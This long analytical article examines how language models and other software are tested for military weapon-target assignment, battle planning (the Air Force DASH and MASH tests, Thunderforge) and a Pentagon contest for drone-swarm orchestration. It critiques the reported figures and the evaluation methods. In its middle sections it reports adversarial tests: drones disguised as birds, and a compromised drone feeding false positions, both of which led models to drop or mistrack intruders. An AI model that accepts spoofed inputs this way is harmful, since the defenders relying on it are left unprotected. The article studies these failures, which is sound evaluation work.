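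Solvers can now assign weapons to targets in much larger problems than before. According to *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, earlier exact methods could not solve cases with even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, solved cases with up to 80 of each. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report solving cases with 10,000 of each on a laptop, so speed is a poor reason to replace a solver with a language model.

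Very simple rules can also be hard to beat. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that spreading identical interceptors as evenly as possible over identical threats is the best choice for a single volley. At the base with twenty-four interceptors and twenty drones, an even spread lets about five drones through, while random assignment lets through eight or nine. If the base can fire in rounds and check the results, *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) finds that an even spread is still a sound choice when nobody knows which threats are hardest to stop. A language model can improve on an even spread only where the threats or their targets differ.

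### What the model replaces

Autenrieb and Ostermann criticise solvers as rigid. Engineers have to decide in advance how to weigh distance against speed or danger, and weights that suit one raid may not suit the next. The simple formulas also score each pairing of interceptor and target independently, although two interceptors might get in each other's way. If the solver runs again every second, small changes in the scores can make interceptors switch targets back and forth.

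The language model receives the same data, including distances, time to impact, danger levels and the previous assignment, and returns a new list of pairings. It replaces the weights and the solver, but ordinary guidance software still steers the interceptors, and someone still has to enter how important each defended site is. The model determines how much that importance counts against distance, and an engineer can't look this up as they could a weight.

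The complaint about switching is weak because a solver can penalise it. If swapping two targets would improve the score by half a point but each swap carries a one-point penalty, the interceptors keep their targets. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) describes a conventional system for defending a site with drones, with built-in limits on reassignment.

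A better argument for a language model's flexibility is that it could use information reported in words. If an officer reported during the raid that 200 people were sheltering in a hangar that had been empty an hour earlier, a language model could use the report directly, whereas a solver would need someone to turn it into a number first. The study did not test this, since all the information about the raid was numerical.

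### An easy raid

In the two-dimensional simulation, ten threats flew in straight lines towards three defended sites, and the ten interceptors were already in the air. By 220 seconds several interceptors had hit their targets, and by 290 seconds all ten threats were gone. The model kept its assignments steady throughout. Autenrieb and Ostermann state that the three conventional methods showed "similar or comparable mission-level performance", but they give no figures.

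The raid had ten interceptors for ten threats, so the model never had to choose which site to leave undefended. Priorities made no difference to the conventional formula either, because when every threat gets exactly one interceptor, the danger scores add up to the same total however interceptors and threats are paired. The raid therefore could not test whether the model sets priorities better than a solver.

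It also gave the model little reason to change the assignment. A good initial pairing usually stays good if the threats fly straight, and the model's instructions were to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. In the procedure Autenrieb and Ostermann describe, the first assignment comes from the Hungarian method or a random draw, before the model makes any assignments. If it came from the Hungarian method, the model could have succeeded by copying it. They nevertheless credit the model with "coherent spatial reasoning" for the sensible pairing at time zero.

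A more informative test would start with a bad assignment and check whether the model repaired it. It could also provide only seven interceptors for the ten threats, or let the threats change course.

### Runs and errors

The study does not report how many times the simulation ran, and the results it presents follow a single engagement. One easy raid cannot establish that a language model is as good as a solver. A system that loses a site in one raid out of ten would still pass a single test nine times out of ten. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used repeated random simulations to compare two conventional ways of directing defending drones against evasive intruders, which succeeded 94.6 and 96.8 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take more than a thousand independent runs of each method.

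The results also omit errors. The software queried the model again if a reply was garbled, and used a conventional solver after repeated errors or timeouts. This is sensible engineering, but the study doesn't report how often either happened, so some of the assignments credited to the model may have come from the solver.

Other experiments suggest that invalid answers are common on harder problems. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 200 business problems, such as scheduling shifts and choosing warehouses, without a solver. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the constraints on 65 per cent of the problems, but on only 30.5 per cent did it also come within 0.1 per cent of the best possible result. Valid answers averaged 89 to 96 per cent of the best possible value, depending on the model. Pairing ten interceptors with ten threats is much simpler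 than most of these problems, so GPT-4o mini may have made few errors. Newer models may also do better.

*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) reports that general-purpose models only occasionally produced valid answers to problems of this kind, while a small model trained for the task produced mostly valid ones. An air force could train a model in the same way, but would give up some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

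In their conclusion, Autenrieb and Ostermann call the work a proof of concept and leave a thorough comparison with solvers to future research.

### Whether the reply comes in time

The model usually answered within one to two seconds. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider this fast enough, because assignment systems typically update every one to two seconds. However, each answer is then based on information that is one update old. That delay hardly matters in a raid lasting nearly five minutes, but it would matter more for Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors, where the whole decision might have to be made within 30 seconds.

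The slowest replies matter more than the typical ones, and the study does not report them. A garbled answer requires a second query, which increases the wait from two seconds to four, and waiting for a timeout before calling the solver could take even longer. Running the solver first would be safer, because its assignment would be ready if the model were late.

A more capable model may also be slower. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) tested language models in a simulated defence against drones. Their low-cost model took a median of 2.0 seconds to answer, and the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol took 5.7. They paused the simulation during each reply, so their results do not include the harm from waiting. At the scale they suggest, an intruder could fly more than 110 metres across a one-kilometre arena in 5.7 seconds.

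### When the coordinator does not know everything

Autenrieb and Ostermann assume that the coordinator has complete information about where every interceptor, threat and defended site is. The threats also flew straight, so it's hard to see what was uncertain, though Autenrieb and Ostermann claim that the system protected the sites "under uncertainty". Real crews have had much less information. USS Gettysburg, for example, shot down an American jet while its identification system was faulty.

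Imperfect sensors also make conventional software less effective. Pandey and Muniraj's system neutralised 99.9 per cent of attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6 per cent when detection was uncertain. A fair comparison should therefore give the language model and the solver the same faulty data.

The closest follow-up from 2026 is an experiment by a different team, Ullah and colleagues. Four defending drones faced two or four intruders for 40 seconds, and each defender could see only part of the arena. In one arrangement, a single language model commanded all four defenders, much as in the German study. In another, each drone had its own model, which adjusted the drone's bids, and a fixed auction outside the models assigned the tasks. In a third, the drones bid without an auction, and several often went after the same intruder.

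Over 240 episodes per arrangement, intruders got through in 32 per cent of episodes against the commander, 29 per cent against the drones without an auction and 15 per cent against the drones with one. All three arrangements used language models, so the results do not show whether an auction without a language model would have done equally well.

The commander rarely sent two drones after the same intruder, but it hardly ever looked for unseen intruders. It ordered scouting in only 16 of 39,077 tasks, and intruders went unseen for 59 per cent of their active time, compared with 41 per cent under the auction. A simulation that reveals every threat from the start can't expose this weakness.

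When one compromised drone misreported an intruder's position, the low-cost model accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes. Its breach rate rose by 12 percentage points, although the margin of error includes zero. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders got through in 4 of the 60 episodes with false reports, compared with 22 for the low-cost model.

### What an independent checker can catch

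The German system includes a small program that checks whether the list in each reply has the right form and matches every interceptor to a threat that exists. This safeguard is valuable because a model could invent a threat. Tso and colleagues found that their models often made a similar error on packing problems, putting items into bins that did not exist.

The program also changes any number outside the permitted range to one within it. If the model assigns an interceptor to threat 12 when there are only ten threats, the interceptor would presumably go after threat 10, which the model did not choose. Rejecting the whole reply would be safer, because a model that lists a threat that does not exist may have misread the rest of the list too.

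A check for valid form would accept the bad assignment in the toy case because each interceptor has one threat and both threats are covered. But the total is 9 instead of 6, and to catch that, the checker has to run a solver and compare the totals. The comparison is useful only if the solver's inputs are right. If the hangar is crowded but the solver still has it marked as empty, the model's assignment will look worse for protecting it, even though it is better. The checker can flag the disagreement, but someone has to find out whether the hangar is occupied.

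Wrong priorities are the hardest errors to catch because the resulting assignment can still be valid. Ullah and colleagues, for example, gave the models pictures of the approaching objects and showed the intruders as drones built from stuffed birds. GPT-6.1 Sol had previously told real birds from intruders well, but it dropped the disguised intruders from pursuit in about 60 per cent of its decisions. As commander, it destroyed 2 of 20 intruders, down from 14. The test used only five starting positions, but the effect was large.

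A one-sentence warning that intruders might look like birds restored GPT-6.1 Sol's performance as commander to 14 of 20, but helped the low-cost model much less. A defender will not always know which disguise to warn about. Fixed rules could catch some of these errors. The intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone could, yet the models ignored some of these fast intruders even though they had the speeds. A checker could stop a model from ignoring anything flying that fast.

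An explanation from the model is a poor substitute for such checks. Autenrieb and Ostermann list easier interpretation as a benefit of their system, and they print an example reply with a short explanation. According to the explanation, the model reassigned interceptors 4 and 8 to deal with the most urgent threat, but the list of pairings above it is identical to the previous assignment. They label this a "potential" reply, and it may be a mock-up. If it is real, an officer who read only the explanation would wrongly believe that two interceptors had changed course.

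Models can also give the wrong score for their own answers. Tso and colleagues found this error on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems for each model. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a valid assignment but reported a score 2.3 times the true one. A checker should therefore recalculate the score from the pairings instead of using the model's.

### How much to let the model decide

The model could supply only the priorities and leave the pairings to a solver. Tso and colleagues think a similar division, in which the model formulates the problem and a solver solves it, is more reliable for most practical uses. This division can still produce errors. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested whether language models could write their own optimisation programs for large problems, and found that the programs usually ran but had trouble satisfying the constraints as the problems grew. It would be safer to use an established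 solver and let the model change only a few of its inputs.

Ullah and colleagues tested how much freedom to give the models over their drones' bids. With little freedom, a model chose from settings written in advance and could lower an intruder's priority but not remove it. With more freedom, it set the weights itself and could reduce the value of a pursuit to zero. With the low-cost model, intruders got through in 15 per cent of episodes when it had little freedom and 53 per cent when it had more.

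With the same freedom, GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the low-cost model. On a perfect network with four intruders, its defence was breached in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 for the low-cost model. But the low-cost model did just as well as GPT-6.1 Sol when it chose from the prepared settings, and it answered almost three times as fast. For a defence that has only seconds to respond, the restricted model looks like the better choice until tests show that a more capable model can use the extra freedom to stop more intruders.

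## Air Force tests of machine-generated battle plans

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing whether software can help with larger battle decisions than pairing interceptors with threats, such as which weapon to use against a target and which aircraft have to support it. It calls the tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, and holds them in Las Vegas with unclassified data. The military participants are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of the tasks in a larger experiment called MASH.

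| Experiment | What the software had to do | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List the possible actions towards a given object, from attack to rescue | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten plans in about 8 seconds; people wrote three in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write whole courses of action | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, 48% of people's |
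| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Suggest actions and write courses of action | No speed or validity figures |

Nearly all of these figures come from the officers who run or took part in the tests.

### How the experiments worked

In DASH-1, four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for American and Canadian battle managers. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the crews went through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The average decision took a seventh as long with the new software. Because the crews always used their usual tools first, practice may explain some of the gain.

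For DASH-2, six companies and a military team had two weeks to write their programs. The Air Force asked reporters not to name the companies. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), based partly on a visit, reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, and that this experiment covered only the choice of weapon. The weapons included Army missile-defence batteries and Navy destroyers, which Air Force crews do not normally direct. Some battle managers found this hard but said it made them think of options they would have missed.

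DASH-3 added British operators and a harder task. A course of action might send a bomber by one of several routes, each with its own tankers, jamming aircraft and risks. Participants had one hour to work on problems ranging from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship.

### Three measures of speed

The figures for DASH-2 in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the tests (he has no connection with Anthropic's Claude model). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports his warning that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The magazine calculated from his figures that the software was 400 times as fast as people, since it wrote 1.25 plans a second and they wrote one every 320 seconds.

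That is a measure of output. An officer waiting for the complete set would have it in eight seconds instead of 960, which is 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team, told DefenseScoop that the software in the same experiment made recommendations sixteen times as fast. His figure may include some of the time people spent working with the software.

Ohlund said the DASH-3 software was "up to 90% faster". If that means it took up to 90 per cent less time, a 19-minute job would take just under two minutes in the best case, which is ten times as fast. He also said the software needed less than a minute, a saving of about 95 per cent, so his two figures don't quite match. The DASH-2 figure of 400 would rise to 4,000 if the software wrote a hundred plans in the same eight seconds, but nobody would get the first plan any sooner.

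The 400-fold figure also leaves out the time people need to check the plans. If an officer takes five minutes to check one plan before using it, the job takes a little over five minutes instead of 16, which is still a valuable threefold improvement.

The figure from MASH is more useful because it includes the crew's own work. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and a week later completed five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's account, and by then his team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared in July.

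### The best of seven tools

The 97 per cent in DASH-3 is the best tool's score. Seven teams took part, six from companies and one from the Air Force, but Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* does not give the other teams' scores. If the seven had scored, for example, 97, 85, 75, 70, 60, 55 and 48, a buyer who picked a tool without knowing the results should expect the average, 70. The 48 per cent for people appears to describe their work as a whole, so the comparison is between the best tool and an ordinary crew.

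The best of several scores also tends to benefit from luck. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80 per cent and judges graded 30 plans from each, the top score would usually be close to 90 per cent. Luck probably does not explain the whole gap in DASH-3, though, because seven tools no better than the crews, graded in the same way, would produce a top score of only about 60 per cent. At least one tool was therefore probably much better than the crews at this exercise, and testing it on new problems would show how much better.

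The exercise was also difficult for the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered some of the material, while the software retained all of it.

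The winning company's staff had put a great deal of work into those documents, standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form their program could use. The "under one minute" figure does not include that work. In a war, someone would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the stock of missiles or the commander's orders changed.

A real crisis involving several armed services would also be unfamiliar and stressful, so the software may have a real advantage when crews most need help. But Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is just one of 13 steps his team identifies in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

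### Who judged the plans

It is unclear who judged whether the plans were valid. Breaking Defense attributes the DASH-3 verdicts to the Air Force in general. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on the crews' performance and workload in DASH-2. None of these accounts names the graders, defines "viable and tactically valid" or says whether the graders knew which plans came from software. Graders who knew might have judged those plans more generously or more harshly.

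In MASH, operators tested the software's reasoning as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the number and quality of the plans rose in the second week. This arrangement helps developers improve the software, but it is a poor test of how the software would perform for a crew that had no contact with them.

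After DASH-1 and DASH-2, officers said that the software made errors at about the same rate as people. That is a low standard if, as the human crews' score in DASH-3 suggests, more than half of a crew's plans can be invalid on a hard problem.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* is an official account of the July 2026 DASH, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. New software measured each run as it happened, so companies and operators could immediately compare results with and without the tools. The article gives no speed or validity figures. Ohlund said that future tests would include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make "valid" even harder to define.

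### Which tools were language models

Some of the tools were probably language models, but the Air Force has not identified which. Ohlund told Osborn (2026) that the 2025 experiments had shown improvements from "agentic workflows, large language models, et cetera". An agentic program carries out a series of steps without waiting for a person to request each one. A colleague of Ohlund's mentioned machine learning, but also "solid coding and programming".

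The output of DASH-2 looks more like the work of conventional software. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An optimiser can easily list and score 300 combinations of aircraft and weapons. A language model running on enough processors could also write 300 short answers, but that would be a strange way to do it. Ohlund also said that one "algorithm fix" would have raised one company's validity rate from about 70 per cent to more than 90, which sounds like a correction to ordinary code.

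It is unclear whether the tool that scored 97 per cent was a language model, so DASH-3 is weak evidence about what a frontier model can do. It is better evidence that some software can write good plans quickly when given carefully prepared data.

### Hallucinations and ordinary mistakes

Press reports that seem to disagree about whether the software hallucinated refer to different experiments. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* uses the word "hallucinations" for DASH-2. Ohlund said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" in DASH-3.

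The disagreement arises partly because these are different experiments and partly because "hallucination" can mean different things. General Claude's example from DASH-2 was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not pick up the target. The aircraft, weapon and target could all be real, but the program left out the weather. A conventional optimiser that didn't account for cloud would make the same mistake. A hallucination in the narrower sense would be a plan that used a missile the base did not have.

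Henley defines hallucinations more broadly, as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs". Under that definition even the best tool presumably produced some, since 3 per cent of its plans were not valid. Ohlund's statement makes more sense if he meant invented facts. The companies designed their tools to avoid these, and a well-known way to do so is to base answers on a fixed set of human-checked documents.

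DASH-3 was also a poor test of whether the developers had solved the cloud problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. If they announced no cloud, a tool that would recommend infrared weapons under cloud could still have scored 97 per cent.

Subtle mistakes like this are more worrying than absurd ones. An officer would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but would have to know the weapon and remember the forecast to see that the infrared sensor was a mistake.

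### Checking ten plans

Suppose each plan has a probability *p* of being valid, and one plan's errors are independent of another's. The probability that all *n* plans are valid is then

$$P(\text{all valid}) = p^n$$

If each plan independently has a probability *p* of being sound, the chance that all ten plans in a set are sound is about 3 per cent when *p* is 0.70 and about 74 per cent when *p* is 0.97. Even the best tool in DASH-3 would therefore produce at least one bad plan in about a quarter of sets of ten.

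But the officer needs only one good plan, and at a success rate of 0.70 the chance that all ten are bad is about six in a million. The difficulty is identifying a good one, because a plan picked at random still has a 30 per cent chance of being bad.

Software errors are often correlated, and DASH-2 provides evidence of this. If a single fix would have raised the share of a company's plans that were valid from 70 per cent to more than 90, one fault caused about two thirds of its invalid plans. A program that leaves out the weather may make the same mistake in every plan it writes on a cloudy day. In the extreme case, all ten plans would be valid on 70 per cent of occasions and invalid on the rest. Ten options would then give the officer no more protection against an invalid plan than one, although they would look reassuringly varied.

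### Checking 6,000 plans

The software in DASH-2 produced 6,000 plans in one hour. Checking them at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, and ten seconds is too short to discover that a sensor does not suit the weather.

The crew had about 20 problems to solve in the hour, which left three minutes for each if it took them one at a time. In that time, it could look at 18 of the 300 solutions if it spent ten seconds on each. If it spent a more realistic minute on each, it could check three, the same number that General Claude said people had written by themselves.

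Nobody has to read all 6,000 plans. The programs ranked their solutions by the commander's intent, a short statement of what the commander wants to achieve, and often included reasons for the ranking. Software can also remove plans that break a fixed rule about range, fuel or weather. Suppose 4,200 of the 6,000 plans are valid, and a filter rejects nine in ten of the invalid plans and one in twenty of the valid ones. This leaves 3,990 valid plans and 180 invalid ones, raising the valid share from 70 per cent to nearly 96 per cent in a fraction of a second.

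But those 180 plans have faults the filter does not test for, and some may rank near the top because of those faults. In the cloudy-day example, a plan with a radar-guided weapon might need two aircraft, while the infrared plan needs only one. If the program ignores cloud, it will rank the infrared plan higher because it uses fewer aircraft. An officer who reads only the first five plans could then see a worse selection than five chosen at random.

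Checking a random sample of plans before a war would help. If experts examine 60 plans that passed the filter and find no faults, probably fewer than 5 per cent of the plans that pass are bad. At a minute per plan, this takes an hour. Experts should also check the top-ranked plans separately, because officers will use those. Both checks would have to include clouds, broken radios and other conditions that the original tests left out.

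### What a ranking leaves out

Even a filter that makes no mistakes changes what the commander decides. In a hypothetical case, a truck across the border keeps launching drones at a base, and an officer asks for ways to stop it. The software finds 300 and ranks them by the chance of destroying the truck within an hour. The first twenty are all airstrikes across the border, using different aircraft. Jamming the drones ranks 40th, and waiting until the truck returns to this side of the border ranks 90th. The officer sees only the top five, each of which would widen the conflict, and approves one.

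A human was in the loop throughout, but whoever told the program to rank options by speed and certainty had already made the most important decision, perhaps months earlier and without this border in mind. People readily accept a machine's recommendation, so an officer in a hurry is unlikely to ask about the option ranked 90th.

Ohlund reasonably answers this by comparing the software to a good staff officer, who prepares the information and packages the options for the general. He says the aim is the "highest quality menu of decisions". Commanders have never seen every idea their staff rejected, and tired staff officers have their own habits. Software can add options by considering a satellite or a ship when the crew would think only of aircraft.

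A commander can find out what a human staff left out more easily than what a program left out. A general can ask a colonel, "Did you think about waiting?" and the colonel will know. A program can answer that question only if its designers made it keep the options it rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. Different staffs also have different habits, while every command that buys the same program will get the same gap in its list of options.

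A better display would show the best plan of each kind, so that the officer compares a strike, a jamming plan and a delay instead of five strikes. It would also show each plan's main assumption beside it ("assumes clear sky over the target"). Neither change would add much to the officer's reading time.

Filtering becomes harder to follow when several programs work in sequence, as they did in MASH. One company's program suggested actions, a second company's ranked weapons for each action, and a third's added the supporting forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory built what it calls an orchestrator, which passes data between the programs and does not command drones. If each program is right 90 per cent of the time and a mistake at any stage spoils the plan, about 73 per cent of the plans will be sound. Each program passes on a ranked list, so a later one may still choose the right option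 if it was ranked second or third, but not if the first program left it off the list.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge, the planning pilot led by Scale AI, uses language models. The Defense Innovation Unit announced the contract on 5 March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Microsoft supplies the models and that Anduril contributes Lattice, its software for combining sensor data. Thunderforge's first users are the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Defense One (2025) reports that they will use it to develop campaigns and allocate resources, and that the contract's value is undisclosed.

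Campaign planning is slower work than DASH. It takes days or weeks, so people have time to read a draft properly and argue about it. According to MeriTalk, the agents are also supposed to run wargames and improve the proposed courses of action. But if the same language model writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same things in both roles.

The announcements are good evidence that the project exists, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relays an October item from Breaking Defense, which claims that "independent testing" found planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. The item describes the tester only as a leading defence research organisation, and it promotes an eBook by Scale AI, which sells the system. It is unclear whether the teams were using Thunderforge.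 The result should count as a vendor's claim until someone publishes the test.

The claim is at least believable. Saving 36 per cent of the time would cut a ten-hour job to 6.4 hours, which is about what one might expect if software writes the drafts and people still check them. Using a control group is also a better design than comparing a crew's second attempt with its first.

The Pentagon is extending machine-generated planning from campaigns to attacks. Agent Network, a project of its central AI office (the CDAO), covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"; the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them. Staff who would catch a weak plan over three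 days could easily miss it if they had only seconds to review it.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

The most dramatic claim about speed comes from a team under Professor Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University in China, which announced a system based on the Chinese model DeepSeek in May 2025. According to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, the system could "assess" 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

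Earlier reports describe a less impressive capability, the automatic generation of scenarios for simulations. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) cites the university's website for this, and Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) also refers to it in its headline. Generating a scenario means setting out the terrain, the forces and the sequence of events, which is much easier than assessing one by working out who would win and why.

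The comparison with people is also odd, because a team that produced 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would finish one every 17 seconds, which is too fast to design a battle. GMT8 Press reports that a commander takes 48 hours to "arrange", which could refer to a single scenario. If so, the reports are comparing one scenario carefully planned by a person with 10,000 generated quickly by a machine.

The software could produce 208 scenarios a second if most of them were variations. DeepSeek probably did not write each one from scratch. It might have written a few templates and had a simple program change the details. Ten kinds of terrain, ten enemy forces, ten kinds of weather and ten starting positions make 10,000 combinations. According to dev.ua, the system builds its scenarios from a knowledge graph (a structured map of facts about the battlefield and how they are connected), which would suit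 this method.

None of these reports contains independent evidence for the claim, and all of them trace back to the university or to Chinese media. They don't specify the hardware or include sample scenarios or an expert's opinion on how many were realistic. It is plausible that a DeepSeek-based scenario generator exists, and American researchers have worked on similar tools for training. The claim that it can assess 10,000 battles in 48 seconds deserves little weight. An officer reading the scenarios at ten seconds each would need almost 28 hours, more than half the time the system is supposed to save.

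## The Pentagon contest to command drone swarms in plain language

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in prizes, for an orchestrator that commands vehicles. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would let one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles in ordinary English. The orchestrator in the Air Force's planning tests only passed data between programs. The Defense Innovation Unit runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a part of Special Operations Command that continues an earlier effort to buy thousands of cheap drones.

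### From spoken orders to "launch to termination"

The software must accept orders by voice, text or touch and work with any manufacturer's vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). NextGenDefense adds that companies don't supply the vehicles, and that the drones must stay within limits set by the operator. Companies had twelve days to apply. In guidance quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon told them to be ready for testing within ten days of learning they had been selected.

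The guidance includes sample orders that vary widely in difficulty. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" names a standard formation, so there is little to interpret. Another order tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which requires recognising a threat.

The contest has five stages, planned to last six months, and a company that fails one stage drops out. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report republished by the Los Angeles Times, describes the sequence. The first stage involves only software, and the contest then moves to live vehicles travelling together by air and sea. Later stages call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

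Bloomberg quotes that last phrase without defining it. It could mean a whole flight from take-off to landing, or include destroying a target. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes it to include engaging targets. That is probably right, since a Pentagon official said at the contest's launch that the software would "directly impact the lethality" of the drones.

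In a related experiment called Swarm Forge, one drone led three explosive drones against three mock tanks on 8 January, and they hit the tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both statements could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the drone then found them again with its camera. If the drone chose the tanks itself, the operator had a much smaller role.

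The contest has taken longer than planned. The Pentagon had selected companies by 11 February, so six months of testing should have ended in August. On 19 November it said that the programme had "advanced" and that it would publish the results at completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested live whether the entries reduced the operator's workload and could connect different kinds of vehicle. No results had appeared by early December, so there is no public evidence of how often any entry misinterprets an order.

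### What the AI companies offered

Most of what is known about the AI companies' entries comes from Bloomberg, which relied heavily on people it did not name.

| Company | Reported part | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its open model translates commands in two partners' bids | Pentagon chose both bids | Company spokesperson, a bid document, unnamed people |
| SpaceX and xAI | The whole project | Pentagon chose the bid | Unnamed people |
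| Google | Unknown | Pentagon chose the bid, then Google withdrew | Company statement, internal records, unnamed people |
| Anthropic | Translating intent and coordinating the fleet | Pentagon did not choose the bid | Unnamed people |

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not bid itself. Two partners had included its open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, in their bids. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that the model would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports much the same limits. It also called xAI the only leading AI lab to bid, but later reports about Google and Anthropic contradict this.

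One of the two bids came from a group led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition. Under its plan, Noda AI supplies the software that controls the drones. A diagram in the bid places OpenAI's model between the operator and the drones, in a section labelled "Orchestrator". This position is compatible with the model only translating the operator's instructions, but it also means that Noda's software may receive only the model's version of them.

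An open model suits the contest because the orchestrator may eventually have to run without cloud access, but it also weakens OpenAI's control. The spokesperson promised to ensure that any use complied with OpenAI's policies, but OpenAI cannot monitor a downloaded model, just as Anthropic cannot monitor Claude once the Pentagon has installed it.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI entered the contest together. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, says they are collaborating on the entire project. One supplier might then provide both the model that interprets an order and the software that carries it out. The two programs might work together better, but an outside company would have less chance to notice a mistake in either.

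Google withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". In a statement reproduced in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, the company said it wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that ethics played a part in the decision.

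Google's withdrawal may not keep its Gemini models out of drone operations. In April the company extended the Pentagon's use of Gemini to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* in Tom's Hardware. Under the contract, the models should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google cannot veto lawful operations.

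Anthropic submitted its proposal during its contract dispute with the Pentagon. A person familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that Claude would translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drones, but would not make targeting or weapons decisions. A human could monitor the system and stop it. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* reports that the company also wanted a joint research programme on developing and testing autonomous weapons safely. Bloomberg could not establish why the Pentagon rejected the proposal.

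If these accounts are right, Anthropic proposed a larger role for its model than OpenAI's partners proposed for OpenAI's. Coordinating a fleet includes deciding which drone goes where, even if someone else chooses every target.

### Whether translating an order is different from deciding

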